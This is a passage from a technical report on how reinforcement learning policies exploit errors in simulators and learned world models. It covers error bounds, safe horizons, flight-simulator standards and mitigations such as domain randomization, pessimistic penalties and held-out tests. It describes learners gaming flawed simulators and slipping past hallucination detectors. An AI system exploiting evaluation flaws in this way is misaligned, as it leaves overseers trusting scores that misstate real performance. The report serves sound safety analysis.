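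A guarantee for every policy requires an error limit everywhere, because a learner can steer toward states that lack one. If the limit is missing for even one state where a policy can stay, as with the drone that hovered beside a wall, some policy may exploit the error at every step. But a team needs a guarantee only for the policy it picks and for the better ones it might have picked instead.

Some errors also have no effect on the score. In an example from Dann and colleagues, the real environment includes a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the correct value, because the static is irrelevant to the task. The premise about every state and action therefore holds for a guarantee that covers all policies and all rewards, which is more than most projects need.

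Given these objections, the argument shows only that existing standards do not bound the risk. Whether any standard could do so depends on how small the error would have to be.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns a limit on a simulator's one-step error into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while studying how many actions a program needs to take in an unknown environment before it can act almost optimally.

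The lemma measures one-step error by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that two predictions do not have in common. Suppose that when a robot puts its foot down on a certain floor, the foot really grips 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time, while the simulator gives 95% and 5%. The two predictions share 90% on gripping and 5% on slipping, so they overlap by 95%, and the distance is 0.05. The general formula for two sets of probabilities p and q is

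½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

For a whole simulator, the model error δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions.

If the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, the original lemma limits the error in any policy's value to

γδ / (1 − γ)².

The denominator is squared because a wrong prediction can lose all future reward, and the simulator can make a new wrong prediction at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, no policy can score more than 100. If δ is 0.02, the formula gives a maximum error of 198, so it doesn't rule out any possible score.

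Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause and removed it. The usual proof lets another 2% of the probability go astray at every step, so after 100 steps it has counted 200% as lost. But probability that has already gone astray cannot do so again. Lobel and Parr track the overlap that remains instead. At least 98% of it survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, or about 13% after 100 steps. Adding up the discounted reward that the lost overlap could affect gives a limit of

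1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

which is about 66 in this example.

No formula that uses only γ and δ can give a tighter bound. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it has a 2% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing afterward. It scores 100 in simulation and about 34 in reality, so the error exactly equals the formula's bound.

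The lemma limits how much the value of a single policy can differ between two models. A team that picks the best policy in simulation can lose up to twice that limit, because the simulator may overestimate the policy the team picks and underestimate the one it should have picked. The limit applies to any policy a learner might try.

Flight tests do not supply the δ that the lemma requires. They compare whole maneuvers, in which errors at different moments can cancel, and each test follows only one path through the possible states.

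### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use the tight limit to calculate how far ahead a learner can plan without risking a large inversion. They measure planning distance by the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. In terms of h, Lobel and Parr's limit is

B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

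Suppose policy π beats π′ by more than ε points in reality, but π′ beats π by more than ε points in the simulator. The two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum equals the amount by which the simulator underrates π plus the amount by which it overrates π′. Neither amount can exceed B, so B must be greater than ε. If B is at most ε, no such inversion exists, whatever policies the learner considers.

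The longest horizon for which this holds is the safe horizon:

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the team tolerates inversions of up to 1 point, the most a policy can earn in one step, this simplifies to

H = 1 + 1/√δ.

The last column below assumes a learner that makes 50 decisions per second:

| Model error δ | Safe horizon in steps | Safe horizon in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.2 |
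| 0.0001 | 101 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 20 |

Making the horizon ten times as long requires an error about a hundred times smaller. A three-minute landing approach has 9,000 steps, so it would need a δ of about 1 in 81 million.

The learner still counts rewards beyond its horizon. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 11 steps away has 35% of the weight of an immediate one. A lemma by Kearns and Singh guarantees only that all rewards after the first 52 steps are together worth at most a tenth of a point. But the weight falls so quickly that this learner would give a crash one second ahead less than 1% of the weight of an equally large immediate loss, which is unsafe in flight.

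These figures partly reflect the choice of tolerance. One point is 9% of the maximum return when the horizon is 11 steps, but only about 1% when it is 101. If the team instead tolerates inversions of up to 10% of the maximum return, the safe horizon becomes

1 + 1/(9δ).

An error of 0.0001 then allows 1,112 steps, or 22 seconds, instead of 2. An error of 0.01 still allows only 12 steps.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks in another respect, because it excludes only inversions in which both gaps exceed the tolerance. If the simulator scores the worse policy slightly higher, the real loss can exceed 1 point, although Lobel and Parr's argument about choosing among policies still limits it to 2 points.

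The theorem is also a worst-case result. In the example that reaches its limit, one action is safe, another has a probability δ of ending all further reward, and the simulator swaps the two. A flight model that confused a safe stall recovery with a dangerous one would have this kind of error. Most errors mislead a learner less than this, so actual inversions may be much smaller than the limit. A simulator with a longer horizon than the theorem allows may still be safe, but the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

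### A simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose an airplane's speed after the next step will be exactly 140 knots, and a deterministic simulator predicts 140.1. The real and simulated distributions put all their probability on different speeds, so they don't overlap and δ is 1. δ would also be 1 if the simulator predicted 300 knots.

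A conventional flight model without simulated turbulence computes a single next state and is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so even an excellent one would have a δ of 1. With a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon would then be 2 steps, or 0.04 seconds, which is too short for the guarantee to be useful.

Randomness can make the same error look smaller by this measure. If gusts scatter the speed by about 1 knot at each step, both in reality and in the simulator, the two predictions become bell curves that overlap by 96%. The distance falls to 0.04 and the formula gives 6 steps, even though the simulator is still wrong by 0.1 knot.

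The theorem covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions, so applying it to airspeed is an illustration. Rounding speeds to the nearest knot would make the number of speeds finite, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because δ depends on the worst state, and a true speed of 140.45 knots and a predicted speed of 140.55 knots round to different values.

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) recommend a different measure for systems like this, the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance one would have to move the probability in one prediction to turn it into the other. When each prediction is a single value, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two values, here 0.1 knot.

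### Errors that fade and errors that grow

The danger of a small error in distance depends on whether later steps shrink or multiply it. Let e be the largest one-step error at any state and action. Let L, the Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states under the same action. If L is 0.9, any difference shrinks by at least 10% per step.

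After one step, the simulator is off by at most e. The next step multiplies that error by at most L and can add another e, for a total of e + eL. After n steps, the total error is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

Asadi and colleagues prove this for a fixed sequence of actions, and also for systems with randomness if one measures error by Wasserstein distance. If e is 0.1 knot, the largest possible errors are:

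| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 knots | Just under 1 knot |
| 1 | 1 knot | 10 knots |
| 1.05 | 1.3 knots | 261 knots |

With an L of 0.9, the total never reaches 1 knot, however long the flight, but with an L of 1.05, the limit after 100 steps is 261 knots. No airliner could gain that much speed in two seconds, so a limit this large gives no useful information. The three systems have the same one-step error, and their limits are still close after 10 steps, so a short test might not distinguish them.

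Asadi and colleagues also convert the limit on the state into a limit on a policy's value, by adding up the discounted errors. If the reward changes by at most K points per knot, the error in the value is at most

γKe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

Suppose e is 0.1 knot, L is 0.9, γ is 0.99 and K is 0.01. The value is then off by at most 0.9 points out of a possible 100. For the same deterministic simulator, the limit based on total variation is 99 points. The 0.9-point limit is lower because it uses the fact that nearby states lead to nearby results.

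That fact has to hold for the reward as well as the motion. If an episode ends in a crash whenever the speed drops below 120 knots, an error of a fraction of a knot can determine whether the policy receives any further reward. A limit on the speed error then puts no comparable limit on the error in the return unless the policy also keeps a margin above 120 knots.

For a learner, L has to describe the aircraft and the policy together, because a policy reacts to what it observes instead of following a fixed sequence. Gentle corrections can make a stable aircraft more stable, but a policy that changes thrust a lot in response to a 1-knot difference can turn small differences into large ones. The learner therefore influences L, and a policy that scores higher in simulation by reacting sharply may also make the simulator's errors grow faster.

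The theorem needs a small L in the simulator or the real system, not necessarily both, and its proof shows where the one-step error has to be small. If engineers know L for the real aircraft under the policy, the error matters only at the states the simulated aircraft visits, which a team can record after training. If they know L only for the simulator, the error matters at the states the real aircraft visits. So checking the error at the states a finished policy visits in simulation can support a guarantee, provided there is independent evidence that the policy keeps the real aircraft stable.

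Slow systems need very small one-step errors. Suppose an airliner takes 20 seconds to close about two-thirds of the gap between its speed and its steady speed. At 50 steps per second, its L is about 0.999. To keep the total error below 1 knot, the one-step error must stay below 0.001 knot, or 0.05 knots per second. Engineers could use existing flight recordings to look for errors of this kind by restarting the simulator from each recorded moment and comparing its prediction with the recording one second later. Current objective tests compare the whole maneuver instead.

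Near a stall, an airplane can become unstable, and a tiny difference may decide which wing drops. L can then exceed 1, and errors can grow quickly. Contact causes the same problem for robots, because a foot may either slip or barely hold from nearly identical starting states. A useful bound is therefore more plausible for an airliner in ordinary flight than for one in a stall or for a robot that has to run and jump.

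### What the standards offer a learner

Flight simulator standards already contain part of what such a bound requires. In the region that flight data support, aerodynamic forces mostly change gradually with speed and angle, so errors are unlikely to be confined to narrow gaps between tests. This matters because testing every combination would be impractical. Ten values for each of six variables, such as speed, height and the rates of pitch and roll, would require a million tests.

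The validation envelope also marks where the model can no longer be trusted. Most robot simulators and learned world models have no comparable envelope that engineers have checked against the real system. A simulator qualified for upset training already calculates the aircraft's position relative to the envelope for the instructor's display. A program could use the same calculation to end an episode when the aircraft leaves the envelope, which would confine a learner to the validated region.

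Standards for an optimizer would have to drop the FAA's allowance for brief excursions into the extrapolated region. An instructor can discount what happens during an excursion because the simulator's response may be wrong, but a learner's update would count any reward earned there in full. If the model gave the aircraft slightly too much lift just beyond the boundary, a policy could learn to cross it repeatedly while keeping each excursion brief enough to comply.

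Keeping the learner inside the envelope would still not be enough to bound the risk. The map shows only angle of attack and sideslip, and a learner could move the rudder rapidly back and forth while both angles stayed small. The handling tests mostly use single, moderate inputs, so they provide little evidence about how accurate the simulator is during such reversals. Timing errors would also matter more for a learner than for a human trainee. The rules allow 100 milliseconds of extra delay in a Level D simulator's motion and instruments, and a learner that acts 50 times per second makes five decisions in that time. A policy tuned to that delay might overcorrect or oscillate in an airplane that responds sooner.

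The envelope's confidence levels are another obstacle because they don't give a value for e. Two simulators could both be rated high-confidence in the same region even if one's errors were ten times as large as the other's.

A standard for training learners could fill these gaps. It would define a region that limits how fast the controls may move as well as the angles of flight, and state the largest one-step error anywhere in that region. It would also require evidence that the finished policy keeps the real aircraft stable and inside the region with some margin. For a policy that met these conditions, the error-growth formula would bound how far the flight could depart from the simulation. The one-step error would be the hardest part to establish, because a finite number of recordings can support such a figure only with assumptions about how smoothly the error varies between them.

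In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, and invited comments until August 12, according to EASA (2026). A separate proposal from November 2025 would set general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that this proposal is awaiting responses to comments and that a second one will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that an AI system performs safely within a declared operational domain, and suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. Neither that paper nor the June announcement mentions a standard for simulators in which a learner trains.

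## Methods that limit exploitation and how well they work

For a learner to exploit a simulator error, the error has to favor a worse policy, the learner has to reach it, the training update has to reinforce the behavior, and the team has to deploy the result without noticing the problem. Researchers have found ways to interrupt each of these steps, but most methods interrupt only one.

### Domain randomization

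Domain randomization trains a policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in physical parameters such as mass, friction and delay. The learner can still encounter every error, but training no longer reinforces a trick that works in only a few versions.

Suppose a gait gains 50 points in a version where the floor grips too well and loses 10 points in each of nine others. A learner that trains only in the grippy version will adopt the gait. Averaged over all ten versions, the gait changes the score by

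(50 − 9 × 10) / 10 = −4,

so a learner that trains in all of them will drop it.

With too few versions, a learner can still overfit to the ones it gets, which is the source of the simulation optimization bias. Muratore and colleagues built a stopping rule around this problem. Their algorithm, SPOTA, dates from 2018 and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a set of simulators at random and trains a candidate policy on them.
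2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference in that reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the average difference. If the limit is below a threshold that the team chose in advance, training stops. Otherwise, the program starts again with more simulators.

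Each reference has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If it still barely beats the candidate, the candidate is probably close to the best available. The advantage also makes the measured difference too large on average, so the estimate is conservative. But this argument assumes that training finds the best possible reference, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. A weak reference makes the candidate look better than it is.

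Each policy got 40 trials on the real ball-balancing plate, five from each of eight starting positions, and ten trials on the real cart and pole. Policies from SPOTA and from another randomization method transferred in most cases, unlike the single-model policies described earlier. This is good evidence that randomization helps, but not that it prevents exploitation, since the single-model policies may have failed only because they lacked robustness, rather than because they exploited simulator errors.

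SPOTA's guarantee assumes that the real machine behaves like some simulator in the randomized range. All the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the plate, and Muratore and colleagues suspect effects that their model left out, such as wear on a plastic gear. Changing the simulator's mass or friction values would not have added those effects.

Domain randomization therefore fails on errors that every version shares. If a bug added 50 points to the example gait's score in all ten versions, the average gain would also be 50, and the learner would adopt the gait. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) write that randomization is unlikely to work when no parameter setting makes the simulator match reality.

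Training can also vary the physics engine. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid policies in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at once. They matched friction, masses and motor settings as closely as they could, so the remaining differences came mostly from how each engine handles contact and advances time. In MuJoCo, which they kept out of training, their policies' success rate was 52.8% higher than that of policies trained only in IsaacSim. The policies trained in all three engines also ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

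Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any individual engine, and whether this is true depends on where the engines are wrong. Suppose engine A is off by 1 centimeter when a foot lands and exact when it slides, while engine B is the reverse. An equal mixture is off by half a centimeter on average in both situations, so its worst error is half as large as either engine's. But if both engines are off by at least 1 centimeter when the foot lands, every mixture of them is too.

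### Pessimism about unsupported states

Pessimistic methods remove the profit from reaching states where the simulator has little data behind it. Two methods from 2020 are the standard examples for learned models. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates how wrong the model may be for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends the episode, with a penalty, when the learner enters a region where the model is unreliable. Dann and colleagues group the two together as methods that penalize a learner for departing from known data.

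The drone that gained 5 false points per step beside a wall would no longer benefit from hovering there if the penalty λu exceeded 5. But the penalty also applies in unfamiliar places where the model is accurate, so the learner gives up some good options.

How well the method works depends on the estimate u. A common way to compute u is to train several networks on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. RWM-U, a recent method for legged robots, subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward. Policies trained with it have run on a real robot.

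*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* tested how well this disagreement matched the model's actual errors. Over predictions of 100 steps, the disagreement ranked the errors well (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 is perfect) but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, they are about 17 times as large as the disagreement indicates.

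A larger λ could make up for a constant understatement, but choosing it requires measurements of the real error. It also doesn't help with mistakes that all the predictors share. The five predictors in RWM-U are separate outputs of a single network, and such outputs are known to differ too little. If all five wrongly predict that a foot won't slip, the learner receives no penalty because their predictions match.

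Making the model more accurate did not solve the problem either. The audit briefly trained 18 copies of the released model on data from the physics simulation used for testing. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, even though policies from the original could walk. In a secondary test, the performance of the developers' own walking policy inside each copy was a better guide than prediction accuracy to whether that copy would produce a working policy.

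Ending an episode when the simulated aircraft leaves the validation envelope would apply MOReL's idea to a flight simulator without requiring a statistical estimate of the error.

The penalty for leaving the envelope would matter as much as the boundary. Suppose a policy loses 1 point for every step it is off course. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose about 63 points over 100 such steps. If leaving the envelope ended the episode without a penalty, the learner would do best by leaving at once, so the penalty has to be larger than the most the policy could lose by staying. Ending episodes at the boundary would also prevent the learner from practicing recoveries that begin outside the envelope.

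### Staying close to human demonstrations

A learner is less likely to reach a strange error if it has to behave much as people do. Designers can enforce this by subtracting a penalty from the return, β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy that imitates demonstrations. For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the simulated reward for action a and π_ref(a) is how often the reference policy chooses it. The table gives the probability of an action that scores 5 points more than the only alternative:

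| Penalty strength β | Reference chooses the action 0.1% of the time | Reference chooses it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A penalty of 1 largely suppresses the rare action and allows the common one, even though both gain the same 5 points in the simulator. This is useful if the demonstrations come from the real system, because people have tried the common actions there. But the penalty suppresses a good idea that nobody has demonstrated just as it suppresses a glitch.

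In an earlier example, a robot arm learned to reach straight through a barrier that was missing from its simulator. A strong penalty would have kept the arm on the slow route around the barrier. But if the real table had no barrier, the same penalty would have kept the arm from finding a better route.

Policies that only imitate demonstrations can't do much better than the people who gave them. *WoVR*, which trains robot policies in a video world model, started from one policy that had learned from a full set of demonstrations and succeeded in 88% of simulated tasks. Further training in the world model raised this to 96%, and a tight limit on how much the policy could change might have prevented some of that gain. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, include a KL penalty, which discourages such change, in a similar method but don't test its effect separately.

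### Building the simulator against the optimizer

Instead of restraining the learner, one can remove the errors it would use. Dann and colleagues propose training a learned simulator against the policy it misjudges most, instead of for average accuracy on its recordings. In the earlier notation, where T is reality and T′ is the simulator, the goal is

min over T′ of max over π of |J_T(π) − J_T′(π)|.

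This is a minimax objective, since the simulator minimizes the gap that an opposing policy maximizes. If the largest remaining gap is 3 points, a team that deploys the policy that performs best in simulation loses at most twice that, or 6 points of real performance, as with the simulation lemma.

Searching directly for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most would require knowing the real value of every policy. Dann and colleagues replace this search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which states change as they do in the real system and the reward at each step is the simulator's error, measured by Wasserstein distance.

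The argument follows a policy through the real system. At each step, the simulator would have predicted a slightly different next state. If the simulator's estimate of future return changes by at most L points per unit of distance between states, an error of size e changes that estimate by at most L × e. Adding up these effects along the path gives

|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ γL × (total discounted error that π collects).

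The term in parentheses is the policy's return in the new problem, so the highest return possible in that problem limits the error in any policy's simulated value. For example, if L is 2 points per knot, γ is 0.99 and the highest possible return is 10 knots of discounted error, no policy's simulated value is off by more than 19.8 points.

This is an upper limit, so the policy that collects the most error isn't necessarily the one whose value the simulator gets most wrong. In the television example, a policy could collect large errors forever by watching the static, even though the static doesn't affect the score.

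The method repeats three steps: a critic network learns where real and simulated transitions differ, a policy collects data there, and the simulator trains on that data. In a test on five simulated control tasks, the initial data mostly left out regions where the motion changes abruptly, such as at ground contact and joint limits. Ordinary training produced errors 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the method's in those regions. For a pendulum, the method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but reduced the error in those regions from 0.178 to 0.081.

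That comparison favors the new method, because it could collect more data where it was needed while the ordinary model trained only on the initial set. In a second, fairer experiment, both methods got a million steps in the target system, and new policies were then trained entirely in the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators, built on data from a policy trying to maximize reward, failed on three.

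The "real" system in these experiments was a physics simulation, so crashes did no damage. On an actual machine, the data-collecting policy would, by design, steer the machine into the conditions that the model predicts worst. That could be acceptable for a small robot arm, but for an airplane those conditions might include a deep stall.

### Tuning the simulator for real performance

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (October 2025) describes a method that adjusts the simulator so that the policy trained in it does well in reality, whether or not the simulator becomes more accurate. An inner loop trains the policy in simulation. An outer loop runs that policy on the real system and changes the simulator's parameters to raise the policy's real-world return.

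The outer loop needs to know how a change in the simulator would alter the trained policy. When training has finished, the gradient g of the simulated return is zero. If a simulator parameter θ then changes, the policy's weight φ has to change as well to bring the gradient back to zero. With one weight and one parameter,

dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ) / (∂g/∂φ).

Suppose a drone learns a thrust φ, in newtons, and its simulated return is −(φ − 10m)², where m is its simulated mass in kilograms. Then g is −2(φ − 10m), and the formula gives dφ/dm = 10, so adding 0.01 kilograms to the simulated mass adds 0.1 newtons to the learned thrust. If the real drone sinks, the outer loop raises the simulated mass.

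In the paper's drone experiment, the target system was a second copy of the simulator. The drone's true mass was 33 grams, and the training simulator started with half that. The policy at first hovered in the wrong place. After the simulator was tuned, the policy hovered almost as well as possible, although the simulated mass settled on a wrong value. Training the policy further on the target system also closed much of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning the simulator is the better choice.

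This approach prevents a bad choice at the top of the ranking but can leave the other options in the wrong order. Training in a drone simulator that uses the wrong mass may produce good hovering but poor climbing. The simulator could also fail the kind of objective test that regulators use for flight simulators.

### Restraining policies in video world models

*WoVR* combines several measures for a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. To keep errors from building up in the predicted video, it starts many practice episodes shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so the video model has less to predict before reaching that point. Midway through training, it also retrains the video model on recordings from the improved policy, much like the repairs described earlier.

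They compared *WoVR* with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these precautions. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, which here stands in for reality. The average success rates were:

| Test | Before training in the model | After WMPO | After *WoVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 88.1% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
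| Real Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Each real arm ran 30 trials on each of three tasks. On the Franka arm, successes rose from 46 of 90 to 72, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. On the less precise Piper arm, they rose from 14 to 26, and the policy still failed in most trials.

Further tests on two of LIBERO's four task groups measured the effect of each precaution separately. The starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time and the full method 82.5%. Success was 79.7% without the late starting points, and 77.5% without retraining on the improved policy's recordings but with the same total amount of data. Each precaution therefore accounted for about 3 to 5 points of the 32.5-point improvement. Before the model was retrained, success inside it could keep rising while success in the target system lagged behind, and the two matched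 better afterward. This is a sign of exploitation, although the researchers did not look for the particular errors that the policy had used.

*HaWMPO* applies a pessimistic penalty to the same kind of model. A separate network gives each short stretch of predicted video a score H, from 0 for reliable to 1 for badly wrong, and the reward R becomes

(1 − αH) × R.

Chen and colleagues trained this detector by comparing predicted videos with recordings of what really happened, then tested it on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged false. Given one false and one accurate clip, the detector scored the false one higher about 94% of the time. The figure for a standard measure of image quality was 31%, worse than guessing, so the false clips tended to look better than the accurate ones.

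In most of the experiments α was 0.3, so the worst possible score removed only 30% of the reward. A false success could still earn 0.7 points, compared with 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. The penalty makes false successes less rewarding than real ones, but a policy that has not yet found a real success still gains by exploiting the model.

The average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 48.7% before training in the model, 60.9% after training without the penalty and 63.7% with it. The penalty raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% in one group but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% in another. In that second group, success reached 66.2% with a stronger penalty (α = 1). On a real G1 robot, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, *WoVR* in 29 and *HaWMPO* in 32. The difference of three successes between *WoVR* and *HaWMPO* could easily be chance.

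### Tests outside the training simulator

A test in another simulator does not stop a learner from exploiting errors, but it can stop a team from deploying the result. It works best if the two simulators have different errors. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies to balance a pole on a cart in three separate implementations of the task, using the algorithm PPO. The average scores, out of 200, were:

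| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in OpenAI Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

Every group of policies performs almost perfectly in the simulator it was trained in. Testing the Bullet policies in either of the other two simulators would show that they depend on something specific to Bullet. For the ODE policies, the result depends on which second simulator is used, since they do fairly well in Gym and badly in Bullet. The table doesn't show which of the three simulators is closest to a real cart and pole, so a poor score suggests that a policy might fail in reality but doesn't prove it.

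A good score is also limited evidence if the simulators share assumptions, such as perfectly rigid bodies. For example, the humanoid policy that learned to stand up passed a simulated test with more detailed collision shapes but still transferred poorly to the real robot.

Real trials don't share the simulator's errors, but they are slow and can cause damage. A team can run them in stages, starting where a failure does little harm, such as at low speed or with the robot on a safety line. If a policy passes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

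1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy trained in simulation completes ten real-world trials without failing, its failure rate could still be up to 26%, at 95% confidence. After 40 such trials, it could still be up to 7%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. These limits apply only to the conditions tested, so success at low speed is little evidence of success at high speed. Comparing the recorded motion with the simulator's prediction for the same commands also helps, because a difference may appear before the policy fails.

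Part of the learning can also happen in real trials. Wagenmaker and colleagues used a simulator to train a set of policies that explore a task without necessarily solving it. They ran these policies on a real robot arm and used the data to learn how to push a puck to a target. This method succeeded in all six attempts, while a policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the environment, exploring this way can require exponentially fewer real trials than direct transfer or learning without a simulator.

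The team no longer uses the simulated score to decide which policy to deploy, so an error that inflates the score does less damage. The drawback is that unfinished policies have to run on the real machine. This is harmless with a puck but would be hard to accept in an aircraft.

### When a test stops being independent

A test gives an unbiased score for a policy only if the score played no part in choosing that policy. Suppose a team has 100 policies, each of which truly succeeds half the time, and tests each one 20 times in a second simulator. The measured success rates will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For the same reason that simulation optimization bias occurs, the top scorer will average about 78%, even though it is no better than the rest.

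Another 20 trials of the winner would bring its score back to about 50%. But fresh trials don't expose a repeatable error. If the second simulator has one, picking the highest-scoring policy favors those that exploit it, and the team is in effect training on the second simulator too.

A team can end up with a policy that suits the errors of both the training simulator and a second simulator used only for testing. The team might change the reward, retrain, check the result in the second simulator and repeat this 50 times. It is then slowly searching for a policy that scores well on the test.

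Automatic checks have the same weakness. SPOTA keeps proposing policies until one passes. If each check has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is too weak, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. SPOTA uses more simulators each time, which makes later checks more precise, but its stated confidence still applies to a single check. In *HaWMPO*, the policy trains directly against the detector's score, so training favors false predictions that the detector misses. The detector's accuracy on 50 ordinary clips doesn't show how accurate it would be on those predictions.

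One way to protect a test is to keep its simulator out of training, as Lei and colleagues did when they trained in three physics engines and held out a fourth. The test stays independent only if the team chooses its policy before running the test. If the policy fails and the team uses the result to improve it, the next policy needs an unused final test. New simulators are hard to find, but a team can often reserve new real-world conditions, such as a floor, payload or robot not used in the earlier work.
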